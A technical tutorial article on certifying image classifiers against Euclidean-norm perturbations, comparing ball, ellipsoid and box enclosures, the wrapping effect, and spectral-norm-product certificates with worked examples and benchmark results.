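# Ball and ellipsoid relaxations in layer-by-layer neural network verification

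## Certifying a network against small Euclidean perturbations

Neural network verification means proving statements about how a trained network behaves on whole sets of inputs. The most studied property is robustness. A robust classifier that labels a picture "7" keeps that label when someone alters the pixels slightly. Brau, Piras and colleagues note in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on certified robustness, that a great many trained networks change their predicted class under perturbations too small to see on a display. Researchers call such perturbed inputs adversarial examples.

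An attack searches for adversarial examples within some radius of an input, and finding one shows that the network is not robust at that radius. Tang (2022) notes in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* that a failed attack does not guarantee that the model is safe at that radius, since a better search might still succeed. A certificate does provide this guarantee, because it is a proof that covers every point within the radius.

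The Euclidean size of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The inputs within distance ρ of a given image form a ball. The first linear layer maps this ball to an ellipsoid, and later layers distort it into a shape that no verifier can compute exactly for large networks. The verifier must therefore enclose the true shape in a simpler one, and much of what it can prove depends on the shape used.

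### The problem as a minimum

A ReLU network alternates between two steps. Linear layer k maps its input x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ to the preactivation vector z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾, where W⁽ᵏ⁾ is a weight matrix and b⁽ᵏ⁾ is an offset vector. The ReLU activation function then sets every negative entry to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The last linear layer outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. We write f(x) for the vector of scores.

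Take an input x̂ of class i and a rival class j. Let c be the vector with 1 in position i, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Then cᵀf(x) is the score of class i minus the score of class j: the margin. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, pose verification as the problem of finding

d_j = min cᵀf(x) over all x with ‖x − x̂‖₂ ≤ ρ.

If d_j is positive for every rival class j, the network assigns the same class to every point in the ball. With ten classes, checking this takes nine minimisations per image, one for each rival.

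Solving these problems exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and it can be slow even for small ones. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) mentions that the exact solver Reluplex can need several hours for one example on a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 neurons. Scalable verifiers therefore compute a lower bound L on d_j instead.

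Suppose the true minimum margin over the ball is 0.8. A verifier that returns the lower bound L = 0.3 has proved robustness, since the margin is at least 0.3 throughout the ball. A verifier that returns L = −2 has given a valid bound but has not proved robustness, because −2 would also be a valid bound if the true minimum were −1.5 and an adversarial example existed. It should then return "unknown", which Brau and colleagues explicitly allow in their definition of a verifier. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) uses the term false negative for a robust input on which a relaxed verifier fails. A sound verifier can produce any number of false negatives, but it never certifies an input that is not robust.

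To compare verifiers, researchers fix ρ, run each one on the same test images and report verified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. Correct classification is a separate condition because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. As Brau and colleagues note, if the network is confidently wrong at x̂, a certificate guarantees that it is also confidently wrong on nearby inputs.

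Verified accuracy is a lower bound on the true share of predictions that are correct and robust, and attacks give an upper bound. Projected gradient descent (PGD) moves the input in steps that lower the margin, and projects it back into the ball whenever it leaves. The PGD upper bound is the share of images on which PGD finds no error, and no sound verifier can prove a larger share robust. If PGD finds no error on 140 of 200 images and a verifier proves 100 of them robust, the true share is between 50% and 70%. The remaining 40 images are undecided because either the attack was too weak to find an error or the verifier was too loose to prove robustness.

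### Why Euclidean distance is worth the trouble

The dominant scalable technique is bound propagation, which replaces each activation with linear bounds and carries them through the network. It works very well on a different set of perturbations, the box, in which each pixel may change by up to ρ independently of the others. In a ball of radius ρ, the squares of the pixel changes must sum to at most ρ². For a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, which has 784 pixels, one pixel may change by ρ if the rest stay fixed, or all 784 may change by ρ/28 each.

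In the 2025 paper, Chiu and colleagues call this dependence inter-neuron coupling. They say it explains why bound propagation performs surprisingly poorly under Euclidean perturbations, since a method that handles coordinates one at a time cannot capture it. They also give a practical motive for verifying against these perturbations, which is that semantic changes to an image are often modelled by perturbing its latent representation, the short code from which a generative network produces the image. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) emphasize this motive more in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, arguing that robustness questions are moving from pixels to latent representations, where Euclidean geometry is the natural model. So far this is only a motivation, since both papers run their benchmarks on classifiers for MNIST digits and the small colour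 photographs of CIFAR-10.

### Shapes and stretching

A ball is the set of points within a fixed distance of a centre. A box allows each coordinate to vary within its own interval, independently of the others. An ellipsoid is a ball stretched or squashed along perpendicular axes, which can have any orientation. If these axes are parallel to the coordinate axes, the ellipsoid is axis-aligned, and one length per neuron describes its shape. A tilted ellipsoid needs a full symmetric matrix Q, the shape matrix, which determines both the directions and the lengths of its axes.

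A weight matrix turns a ball of radius 1 into an ellipsoid whose half-axis lengths are the matrix's singular values. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. The largest divided by the smallest is the condition number, which measures how elongated the ellipsoid is and equals 1 when the ellipsoid is a ball. For example, a matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by ½ turns a unit disc into an ellipse with half-axes 3 and ½, so the matrix has spectral norm 3 and condition number 6.

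### How far a set reaches

Comparing enclosures requires a measure of size, and the useful one depends on direction. For a set A and a direction c, the support function is

h_A(c) = max cᵀx over all x in A,

in the form that *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives. Picture a flat wall at right angles to c, sliding in from far away until it touches the set. The support function records where the wall stops. *The Convex Geometry of Integrator Reach Sets* (2019) points out that these walls, taken over all directions, determine a compact convex set completely.

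The reach has a closed form for the common shapes. Below, u is a free vector, ‖c‖₂ is the Euclidean length of c, and ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

| Set with centre x̂ | Its points | Reach in direction c |
|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius ρ | x̂ + ρu, with ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1 | cᵀx̂ + ρ‖c‖₂ |
| Box of half-width ρ | x̂ + ρu, each uᵢ between −1 and 1 | cᵀx̂ + ρ‖c‖₁ |
| Axis-aligned ellipsoid with half-axes dᵢ | x̂ + (d₁u₁, …, dₙuₙ), with ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1 | cᵀx̂ + √(Σ dᵢ²cᵢ²) |
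| Ellipsoid with shape matrix Q = GGᵀ | x̂ + Gu, with ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1 | cᵀx̂ + √(cᵀQc) |

The first two rows show why a single number for "size" is not enough. The ball and the box around it reach equally far along a coordinate axis, but along the diagonal, where all entries of c are equal, the box reaches √n times as far from the centre in n dimensions, or 28 times as far for an MNIST image. A verifier that replaces the ball with the box therefore gets the same bound along an axis but a much looser one along the diagonal.

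One convex set encloses another exactly when it reaches at least as far in every direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes a relaxation's soundness to containment and its tightness to how little volume it adds. Volume is only a rough guide to tightness, because a thin spike adds almost no volume but can make a bound much looser if it points in the direction being bounded.

Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, observe that the largest value of cᵀf(x) over an input set 𝒳 is h(c), the support function of the output set f(𝒳) in direction c. When cᵀf(x) is the margin of the correct class over a rival, the smallest margin is therefore −h(−c), where h(−c) measures how far the outputs extend towards the rival class. If an enclosure of f(𝒳) overestimates h(−c) by more than the smallest margin, the verifier cannot prove robustness.

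The reach of a linear layer's output can be computed exactly from the reach of its input. Since cᵀ(Wx + b) = (Wᵀc)ᵀx + cᵀb, the output's reach in direction c equals the input's reach in direction Wᵀc, plus the constant cᵀb. Approximation comes from ReLU and from storing the output in a simpler shape.

### Carrying a set forward, or a direction back

Layer-wise verification encloses everything a layer can produce in a set, uses that set as the input to the next layer, and repeats this until it reaches the network's output. If the set is larger than necessary at one layer, the excess passes to the next layer, which may enlarge it further.

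Forward set propagation passes a set of possible values through the network one layer at a time. In the box version that Tang describes, the verifier computes the lowest and highest value of each preactivation over the incoming box, applies the activation function to those two endpoints, and passes the resulting box to the next layer. This is sound for ReLU because ReLU never decreases. Other methods propagate a ball or an ellipsoid in the same way.

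Backward bound propagation passes a linear function through the network, rather than a set as forward propagation does. It starts at the output with the margin direction c and writes the margin as a linear function of the last ReLU's outputs. It then replaces each ReLU with a straight line, chosen so that the result is a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the preactivations one layer down. Substituting z = Wx + b carries this bound through the linear layer exactly. Repeating these steps gives a single linear function gᵀx + h of the network's input, whose minimum over the ball is gᵀx̂ + h − ρ‖g‖₂. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) gives this last step for general norms and counts the input as verified if the resulting margin bound is above zero.

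A small network from the appendix of the 2025 paper by Chiu and colleagues shows the difference. Its two inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 centred at (1, 1). The first layer swaps them, and the second maps the pair (p, q) to (q − p, p − q). The output is −ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are the second layer's preactivations. Neither input is negative anywhere in the ball, so the first ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the output is minus the absolute difference between the two inputs. Its true minimum is −√2, about −1.41.

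- Forward, with boxes: the first layer's values lie in [0, 2], so z₁ and z₂ each lie in [−2, 2], and the output cannot fall below −2 − 2 = −4.
- Backward: on [−2, 2] the line t/2 + 1 lies above ReLU(t), so the output is at least −(z₁ + z₂)/2 − 2. One layer down, z₁ + z₂ = (q − p) + (p − q) = 0. The bound is −2.

The forward pass lost the fact that z₁ and z₂ are always opposites, and the backward pass recovered it when the two terms cancelled. But the choice of line in the backward pass still depended on the interval [−2, 2], and every backward method needs such intervals. The verifier can obtain them by treating each hidden neuron as if it were the output and solving a smaller verification problem for it. Salman and colleagues warn that this may mean solving millions of sub-problems in a practical network. The choice of enclosing set therefore matters in both the forward and backward passes.

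### Geometric and functional loss

The backward bound of −2 is still below the true minimum of −√2, and this gap can determine whether a network is certified. Adding 1.8 to the margin raises the true minimum to 0.39 and the bound to −0.2, so the network is robust but the bound is too loose to prove it. In the 2026 paper, Chiu and colleagues trace this kind of looseness to two sources.

Geometric loss comes from enclosing the reachable preactivations in a larger, simpler set. In the miniature network, the reachable pairs (z₁, z₂) form a line segment from (−√2, √2) to (√2, −√2), which the verifier replaced with a square of side 4. The maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 0 on the segment and 4 on the square, at the corner (2, 2), where both preactivations are positive. No input produces this pair, but the linear bound must still hold there. The bound equals the function at that corner, so raising its offset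 above −2 would make it invalid on the square. Over the segment alone, the same slopes would permit an offset of −√2 and the bound would be exact, so all of the loss in this example is geometric.

Functional loss comes from restricting the linear bounds that the verifier builds over its set, whatever that set is. If the verifier is given the exact segment but must use slopes (−1, 0) instead of (−½, −½), it has to lower the offset to −2√2 to stay below the true function at both ends. The bound over the segment is then −3√2, about −4.2, which is worse than the bound from the crude forward pass with boxes, even though the set is exact. The slopes in this example are deliberately poor, but a verifier that reuses slopes computed over a different set can also end up with poor ones.

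In practice, reducing one of the two losses makes the other harder to reduce. Each coordinate of a box can be handled separately, so good lines take little computation to find, but the box fits the reachable set loosely. A tilted ellipsoid fits much more closely, but finding good lines then requires solving a joint problem over all the neurons in the layer.

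## One linear layer worked by hand

Geometric loss can appear at the first linear layer, before any activation function. For a single layer, a few lines of algebra give the exact size of the loss.

### From ball to ellipsoid

Every matrix W has a singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ. The matrices U and V are orthogonal, meaning that they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths. Σ is zero except for the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … on its diagonal. An input in the ball of radius ρ around x̂ has the form x̂ + ρs with ‖s‖₂ ≤ 1, so the preactivation is

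z = ẑ + ρUΣVᵀs, where ẑ = Wx̂ + b.

The product acts from right to left. Vᵀ rotates the unit ball, which leaves it unchanged. Σ stretches coordinate i by σᵢ, which makes an axis-aligned ellipsoid. U then rotates that ellipsoid so that its axes lie along the columns of U, which are the left singular vectors u₁, u₂ and so on. The image of the ball is therefore an ellipsoid centred at ẑ, with semiaxes of length ρσᵢ along uᵢ.

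The smallest ball containing this ellipsoid has radius ρσ₁. No smaller ball can contain it because the points ẑ + ρσ₁u₁ and ẑ − ρσ₁u₁ are both in the image and lie 2ρσ₁ apart. Ball-to-ball propagation multiplies the radius by the spectral norm σ₁, so it finds the smallest possible ball for a single layer, and all of its looseness comes from using a ball. In direction uᵢ, the image extends ρσᵢ from its centre while the ball extends ρσ₁, so the ball is too wide by a factor of σ₁/σᵢ. This factor is 1 along the longest axis and equals the condition number along the shortest.

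For a square matrix, the ball's volume is the image's volume times the product of these ratios, which can be very large even when each ratio is small. Suppose a layer has 100 singular values, 50 equal to σ₁ and 50 equal to σ₁/2. The ball is at most twice as wide as the image in any direction, but its volume is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as large. The factor of two is more informative than the volume ratio for bounding a given margin.

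### Flat images

If a singular value is zero, the image has no width in the corresponding direction. The ball still extends ρσ₁ in that direction, so the ratio of its width to the image's is unbounded.

This happens when W is rank-deficient, for instance when one row is a multiple of another, and in every layer with more outputs than inputs, since the image of n inputs has at most n dimensions. Convolutional networks often begin with such a layer. In the 2025 paper by Chiu and colleagues, the first layer of the largest CIFAR-10 network, ConvLarge, maps 3,072 inputs to 32,768 preactivations. The image of an input ball therefore has zero width in at least 29,696 directions, about 91% of the total, while the enclosing ball has its full radius in each.

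However, a flat direction does not always loosen the bound. In the miniature network of the previous section, the second layer has singular values 2 and 0. It turns a disc of radius 1 into a line segment of half-length 2, which ball-to-ball propagation encloses in a disc of radius 2. The network's output is −ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), which lies below the linear function −(z₁ + z₂)/2 by (|z₁| + |z₂|)/2. Over the disc of radius 2 this gap is at most √2, and it reaches √2 at (√2, −√2), an end of the segment. The disc therefore gives the same offset as the segment, −√2, and Chiu and colleagues obtain the exact minimum from it. Extra points loosen a bound only if some of them are worse for that bound than every point of the true image.

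### A layer with two inputs and two outputs

Chiu and colleagues show where a ball fits badly by applying the matrix W with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5) to the unit disc centred at the origin. The singular values of W are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, which has rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 2.5). Its trace is 3 and its determinant is 1, so the eigenvalues solve t² − 3t + 1 = 0 and equal 2.618 and 0.382. The singular values are therefore 1.618 and 0.618, and the condition number is 2.618.

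The image is an ellipse with these two semiaxes. Its long axis points along (0.230, 0.973), about 13° away from the vertical, and its short axis along (0.973, −0.230). Since 1.618 × 0.618 = 1, the image has the same area as the original disc.

Three simple shapes can enclose it:

- The smallest disc has radius 1.618 and 2.618 times the area of the image.
- An axis-aligned ellipse from a formula in the same appendix has semiaxes 0.851 and 1.902, and 1.618 times the area. The formula takes the lengths of W's rows and scales them up by a common factor until the ellipse covers the image. In two dimensions, no axis-aligned ellipse around the image has a smaller area.
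- The smallest box has half-widths equal to the row lengths, 0.707 and 1.581, and 1.42 times the area.

The box ranks first by area, but the ranking changes when the shapes are compared by how far they extend from the centre in particular directions.

| Direction | Image | Ball | Axis-aligned ellipse | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate axis, (1, 0) | 0.707 | 1.618 | 0.851 | 0.707 |
| Second coordinate axis, (0, 1) | 1.581 | 1.618 | 1.902 | 1.581 |
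| Long axis of the image, (0.230, 0.973) | 1.618 | 1.618 | 1.862 | 1.701 |
| Short axis of the image, (0.973, −0.230) | 0.618 | 1.618 | 0.936 | 1.051 |

The box is exact along both coordinate axes, the ball is exact along the image's long axis, and the ellipse is the tightest of the three along the short axis. Each can prove a margin positive when the other two cannot. For example, the margin 1 + 0.973z₁ − 0.230z₂ has a true minimum of 0.38 over the image. The ellipse gives a lower bound of 0.06, which proves robustness, while the box gives −0.05 and the ball −0.62. For the margin 1.6 − z₂ only the box gives a positive bound, and for 1.65 − 0.230z₁ − 0.973z₂ only the ball does. This is a reason for a verifier with enough compute to keep more than one enclosure and use their intersection.

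The ellipse's largest overestimate is in a direction not listed in the table. Chiu and colleagues (2026) derive it by dividing each output coordinate by the ellipse's semiaxis in that coordinate. This turns the enclosing ellipse into a unit ball, so the argument for balls applies, and the largest overestimation factor is the condition number of the rescaled matrix. Here that number is 1.618, reached in the direction (0.913, −0.408), where the ellipse extends 1.098 and the image 0.679. Giving each neuron its own length cuts the worst overestimate from 2.618 to 1.618. If W is badly conditioned even after rescaling, the ellipse can be as poor an enclosure as the ball.

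The 2025 paper by Chiu and colleagues prints the wrong numbers for this example. The caption gives the ball a radius of 1.5302 and the ellipse semiaxes of 0.5464 and 1.9360, as does the copy in the US National Science Foundation's repository. Neither shape can enclose the image, which reaches 0.707 and 1.581 along the coordinate axes, the half-widths that the paper's next figure correctly gives for the box. A verifier using a ball of radius 1.5302 would wrongly certify that the margin 1.55 − z₂ is positive, although that margin falls to −0.03 on the image. But the paper's formulas are correct and give the values used here, and its experiments do not depend on this example.

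### Adding more layers

The same matrix also satisfies W² = I, so two such layers in a row, with no activation between them, map every input to itself. The true image of the unit disc after two layers is therefore the unit disc.

Ball-to-ball propagation gives a disc of radius 1.618 after the first layer and 1.618² = 2.618 after the second. The second layer actually stretches the short axis of the first layer's image by 1.618 and scales the long axis by 0.618. Replacing the ellipse with a disc loses the distinction between the axes, so the verifier must allow for a stretch of 1.618 in every direction. Multiplying the two layers' spectral norms is exact only when the long axis of the first layer's image lies along the direction that the second layer stretches most, and in this example the two are perpendicular.

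Each further pair of layers multiplies the radius of the propagated ball by 2.618. After 2m layers the ball has radius 2.618^m, while the true set is still the unit disc.

| Layers | True image | Ball radius | Ellipse semiaxes | Box half-widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tilted ellipse, 1.618 and 0.618 | 1.618 | 0.851, 1.902 | 0.707, 1.581 |
| 2 | unit disc | 2.618 | 1.150, 1.757 | 1.144, 1.851 |
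| 4 | unit disc | 6.854 | 1.190, 1.998 | 2.070, 3.567 |
| 10 | unit disc | 123 | 1.204, 2.084 | 13.4, 23.2 |

The box, which had the smallest area after one layer, grows by about 37% per layer in the long run, while the axis-aligned ellipse almost stops growing after a few layers. This is because W acts as a reflection when the second coordinate is measured in units √3 times as large. In those units, an ellipse whose semiaxes are in the ratio 1 to √3 is a circle, so W maps it exactly to itself. The propagated ellipse approaches that ratio within a few layers.

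This does not hold for axis-aligned ellipses in general. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (−3, −2) is also its own inverse, but it maps no axis-aligned ellipse to itself. Under the same formula, its ellipse eventually grows by a factor of 3.73 per layer, which is the same rate as the box and not much better than the ball's 4.24. Whether an axis-aligned ellipse limits the compounding depends on whether rescaling individual neurons can make the layers nearly length-preserving.

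The same overestimate can occur in a network with ReLU. Suppose the first layer adds a bias of 2 to each output. All points in the image, the ball, the ellipse and the box around it then have positive coordinates, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The second layer again produces a disc of radius 1, and a verifier that carries balls forward still reports a radius of 2.618.

A backward pass would give the exact reach of 1 here, because it multiplies the two weight matrices to get W² = I before it measures any length. The loss still occurs in backward methods if they take their intermediate bounds from sets propagated forward.

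### The wrapping effect

Numerical analysts call this problem the wrapping effect, and they met it long before anyone verified neural networks. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a range guaranteed to contain it. Ramon Moore, who developed it in the 1960s, used it to enclose the solutions of differential equations. Such a computation advances a set of possible states through many small time steps and encloses the result in a new box after each one. If the dynamics rotate the set, each box is larger than the set it encloses, and the next step rotates and encloses that larger box, so the excess accumulates.

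The simplest case is a square rotated by 45°. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original. Eight such rotations make a full turn, so the true set ends where it began, but if a new box is drawn after each one, the final box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide as the original square.

A ball passes through the same eight rotations without any loss, because a rotated ball is still a ball of the same radius. It loses precision when a layer stretches some directions more than others. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, a box returns to its original size, but a ball ends up with four times its original radius. The box grows under rotation because it cannot represent orientation, and the ball grows under stretching because it cannot represent unequal lengths. An axis-aligned ellipse can represent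 unequal lengths, but only along the coordinate axes, so it can still grow when a layer tilts it.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) isolates the effect for boxes in deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices without activations. If every input coordinate can vary by up to ε in either direction, the smallest box around the final output has half-widths |W⁽ᴸ⁾⋯W⁽¹⁾|ε, where the bars replace each matrix entry with its absolute value and ε stands for a vector with all entries equal. Enclosing the output in a box after every layer gives |W⁽ᴸ⁾|⋯|W⁽¹⁾|ε instead. This box is at least as large because taking absolute values before multiplying prevents terms of opposite sign from cancelling.

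Applying this section's matrix W twice shows the difference between the best box and the layer-by-layer box. The top-right entry of W² is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0, but the same entry of |W|² is 0.5. For ε = 1, the best box after two layers has half-widths (1, 1), and the layer-by-layer box has half-widths (1.5, 2.5). Mao and colleagues call the ratio of the best width to the layer-by-layer width the tightness, which here is 0.67 for the first output and 0.4 for the second.

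Mao and colleagues prove that two layers reach a tightness of 1 for every input box only if, for each pair of an input and an output, the contributions through all the hidden neurons have the same sign. If the product of the two matrices is a d × d matrix with no zero entries, this condition leaves only 2d − 1 of its d² signs free to choose. They also show that tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth in randomly initialised deep linear networks.

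ReLU networks behave similarly. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) reports that interval widths in a given pre-trained network increase exponentially with the number of layers, and identifies this as the wrapping effect. Training on interval bounds can counteract it. Mao and colleagues find that networks trained this way come close to a tightness of 1 but have lower ordinary accuracy. They also find that high tightness is not generally necessary for robustness. If a robust network has loose interval bounds, the verifier has to use a method that gives tighter ones.

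Work on differential equations suggested storing the matrix instead of enclosing its effect. A rotated box can be stored as an orthogonal matrix and an upright box, without multiplying them. Arnold Neumaier's 1993 work on the wrapping effect developed an arithmetic of ellipsoids. Ellipsoids suit linear steps because a linear map takes an ellipsoid to another ellipsoid, so no enclosure is needed. With a full shape matrix Q, the unit disc in the example starts as Q = I. The first layer changes Q to WWᵀ, which is the tilted ellipse, and the second changes it to W(WWᵀ)Wᵀ = I, which is the unit disc again.

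## Multiplying spectral norms through a whole network

A shape matrix has one entry for every pair of neurons in a layer. The least computationally demanding verifier for Euclidean perturbations instead stores only a ball's radius for each layer. This verifier, which Chiu and colleagues call LipNaive in their 2025 paper, applies ball-to-ball propagation to every layer in turn.

### The certificate

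Each linear layer multiplies the radius by its spectral norm ‖W‖. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the ball after ReLU has a new centre but keeps the same radius. After N − 1 layers, the input ball of radius ρ around x̂ has become a ball of radius ‖W⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾‖⋯‖W⁽¹⁾‖ρ.

At the last layer the verifier only needs the margin, which is a linear function of the incoming values with coefficients cᵀW⁽ᴺ⁾. Over a ball of radius r, this function falls below its value at the centre by at most r‖cᵀW⁽ᴺ⁾‖. Therefore

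cᵀf(x) ≥ cᵀf(x̂) − ρ‖cᵀW⁽ᴺ⁾‖‖W⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾‖⋯‖W⁽¹⁾‖

for every x in the ball. If the margin at x̂ is 0.6 and the norms multiply to 1.5, the network is robust against that rival class at every radius below 0.4.

The image affects the bound only through its margin, so a verifier can compute the norms once and reuse them for every image. In the 2025 experiments, computing the norms took between 0.02 and 1.2 seconds per network.

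The product of all the spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the smallest L such that any two outputs are at most L times as far apart as their inputs. Virmaux and Scaman (2018) showed in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, and that the estimates then in use could be far too large.

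### When the product is exact

If two inputs to the pair of layers W⁽²⁾ReLU(W⁽¹⁾x) differ by δ, their preactivations differ by W⁽¹⁾δ. ReLU multiplies each entry of this difference by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is 1 for a neuron that is active at both inputs, 0 for one that is inactive at both, and in between for one that switches. If D is the diagonal matrix of these factors, the outputs differ by W⁽²⁾DW⁽¹⁾δ.

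This difference is ‖W⁽²⁾‖‖W⁽¹⁾‖ times as long as δ only if the two layers line up as in the previous section. W⁽¹⁾δ must lie along the longest axis of the first layer's image, and the unit vector u along that axis must be a direction that W⁽²⁾ stretches most. With ReLU, every neuron with a nonzero entry in u must also be active at both inputs, because otherwise D would shorten the vector. In a deeper network, these conditions must hold at every layer for the same pair of inputs.

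SeqLip, an algorithm from the same 2018 paper, tightens the product by treating consecutive layers in pairs. It takes the singular value decomposition of each layer and looks for the D that lets a pair stretch a vector most, even if no input produces that D. The search covers a cube with one dimension per neuron. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that this search soon becomes intractable as networks grow. Virmaux and Scaman therefore proposed heuristics for very large networks.

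A short calculation shows roughly how much misalignment can lower the product of norms. Let v be the direction that W⁽²⁾ stretches most. For a given D, the pair stretches some vector by at least ‖W⁽²⁾‖‖W⁽¹⁾‖ |vᵀDu|. The sum vᵀDu is largest when D keeps the neurons where u and v have the same sign and drops the rest. If u and v are independent random directions in a wide layer, this maximum is close to 1/π, or 0.32. SeqLip can then lower the product by at most a factor of about π for each ReLU layer, or about 31 for a network with three of them. Trained layers are not random, so the actual reduction may be larger or smaller.

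Two layers that both use the self-inverse matrix from the previous section have a norm product of 2.618. With a ReLU between them and no biases, the exact Lipschitz constant is 1.118, which occurs where exactly one of the two hidden neurons is active. Where both are active, the layers cancel and the stretch is 1, so switching one neuron off makes this network's output more sensitive.

### Small and large norm products

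The product can still give a useful certificate if it is small. Chiu and colleagues (2025) retrained all nine of their benchmark networks to have small spectral norms. They trained each network normally, then trained a new copy from scratch to match the original's outputs while penalising the copy's spectral norms. The target was a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the resulting products range from 0.79 to 5.13.

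In the 2026 paper, Chiu and colleagues added five networks that earlier researchers had trained without such a penalty. The table compares them with three of the nine regularised networks. The three small MNIST networks share one architecture, and the four small CIFAR-10 networks share another. NOR stands for normal training, and ADV or Adv for training on adversarial examples.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Norm product | ρ | LipNaive verified accuracy | PGD upper bound |
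|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall, regularised | 87.5% | 1.14 | 0.3 | 77.5% | 84.5% |
| MNIST CNN-small NOR | 98.5% | 1132.08 | 0.15 | 0% | 98% |
| MNIST CNN-small ADV | 98.5% | 513.95 | 0.25 | 0% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A, regularised | 62% | 0.99 | 24/255 | 39% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small NOR | 80.5% | 325.31 | 8/255 | 0% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 70.5% | 632.41 | 32/255 | 0% | 63.5% |
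| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4 | 60.5% | 445.97 | 32/255 | 0% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, regularised | 74% | 5.13 | 8/255 | 47.5% | 72.5% |

An image needs a margin of roughly ρ times the norm product to be certified. This margin is about 0.34 for the regularised ConvSmall and 170 for the normally trained network with the same architecture. The smallest among the five unregularised networks is about 10, for CIFAR-10 CNN-small NOR.

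These networks can be robust despite the zeros. On MNIST CNN-small ADV, PGD finds no adversarial example for any image the network classifies correctly, and the strongest verifier in the 2026 paper proves 96.5% of the test images robust. The norm product therefore greatly overestimates how fast the margin can fall near almost all of these images.

On the regularised networks, LipNaive often verifies more images than far more elaborate methods. It verifies 47.5% on CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, compared with 2.5% for α-CROWN, a bound propagation verifier that tunes its linear bounds by gradient steps. Three stronger relatives of α-CROWN verify at most 6% and take up to 289 seconds per image. LipNaive also verifies 77% on MNIST ConvLarge, 29% on a small fully connected MNIST network at the much larger radius of 1, and between 33% and 39.5% on the five smaller CIFAR-10 networks.

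But the regularised networks are much less accurate. The regularised MNIST ConvSmall classifies 87.5% of the images correctly, compared with 98.5% for the normally trained network. On CIFAR-10, the figures are 62% and 80.5%. The training runs also differ in other ways, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference. Adversarial training does not reliably lower the product, since both adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks have larger products than the normally trained one.

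### Making a single radius work better

Several older methods keep the single radius but make it fit the network more closely. Orthogonal layers go further than a norm penalty because they only rotate or reflect the ball, so the linear step causes no geometric loss.

ReLU can still shorten a vector afterwards. The MaxMin activation avoids this by taking values in pairs and outputting the larger of each pair, then the smaller. Unless a pair is tied, MaxMin only reorders the entries of a small perturbation, so a network of square orthogonal layers with MaxMin preserves the perturbation's length, and the norm product is exact. Huang, Zhang and colleagues observe in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) that requiring exact orthogonality can be too restrictive, and that most later work constrains the norms less strictly.

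Huang and colleagues replace the global product with a local one that depends on the image. They first enclose each layer's preactivations in a box. If a neuron's upper bound is zero or less, its output is zero throughout the input ball, so they delete its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the one after it. Deleting a row or column cannot increase a spectral norm, so the local product is never larger than the global one.

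A toy network in their appendix shows why deletion alone may achieve little. The first two layers multiply three coordinates by 3, 2 and 1, and the last layer adds them up. The global product is 3 × 3 × √3, or 15.6. Within radius 0.1 of the input (1, −1, 0), the second neuron of each hidden layer is always inactive. Removing both neurons lowers the bound only to 3 × 3 × √2, or 12.7, because the first neuron of each layer, which contributes the factor of 3, remains.

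Huang and colleagues therefore also cap each ReLU at a learnable maximum. With a cap of 1, the first neuron of each hidden layer outputs 1 for every input in the ball, so the verifier can delete it as well. Only the third coordinate remains, and the bound falls to 1, which is exact.

The method works much better when the network is trained with it. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, applying the local bound to a trained network raised its certified accuracy from 51.3% to 51.8%. Training with the local bound gave 54.3%. With MaxMin in place of ReLU, a network using local bounds reached 60.7%, compared with 59.2% for a network with orthogonal convolutions.

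Local bounds also take more computation, since the norms differ from image to image. Huang and colleagues compute them by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. The estimate approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping too early can give a radius that is too small and an invalid certificate. The second-to-last layer of their CIFAR-10 network needed 137 iterations on average. However, only 13.8% of the images needed a local bound, because the global product had already certified 51.0% and the other 35.2% were either misclassified or successfully attacked by PGD.

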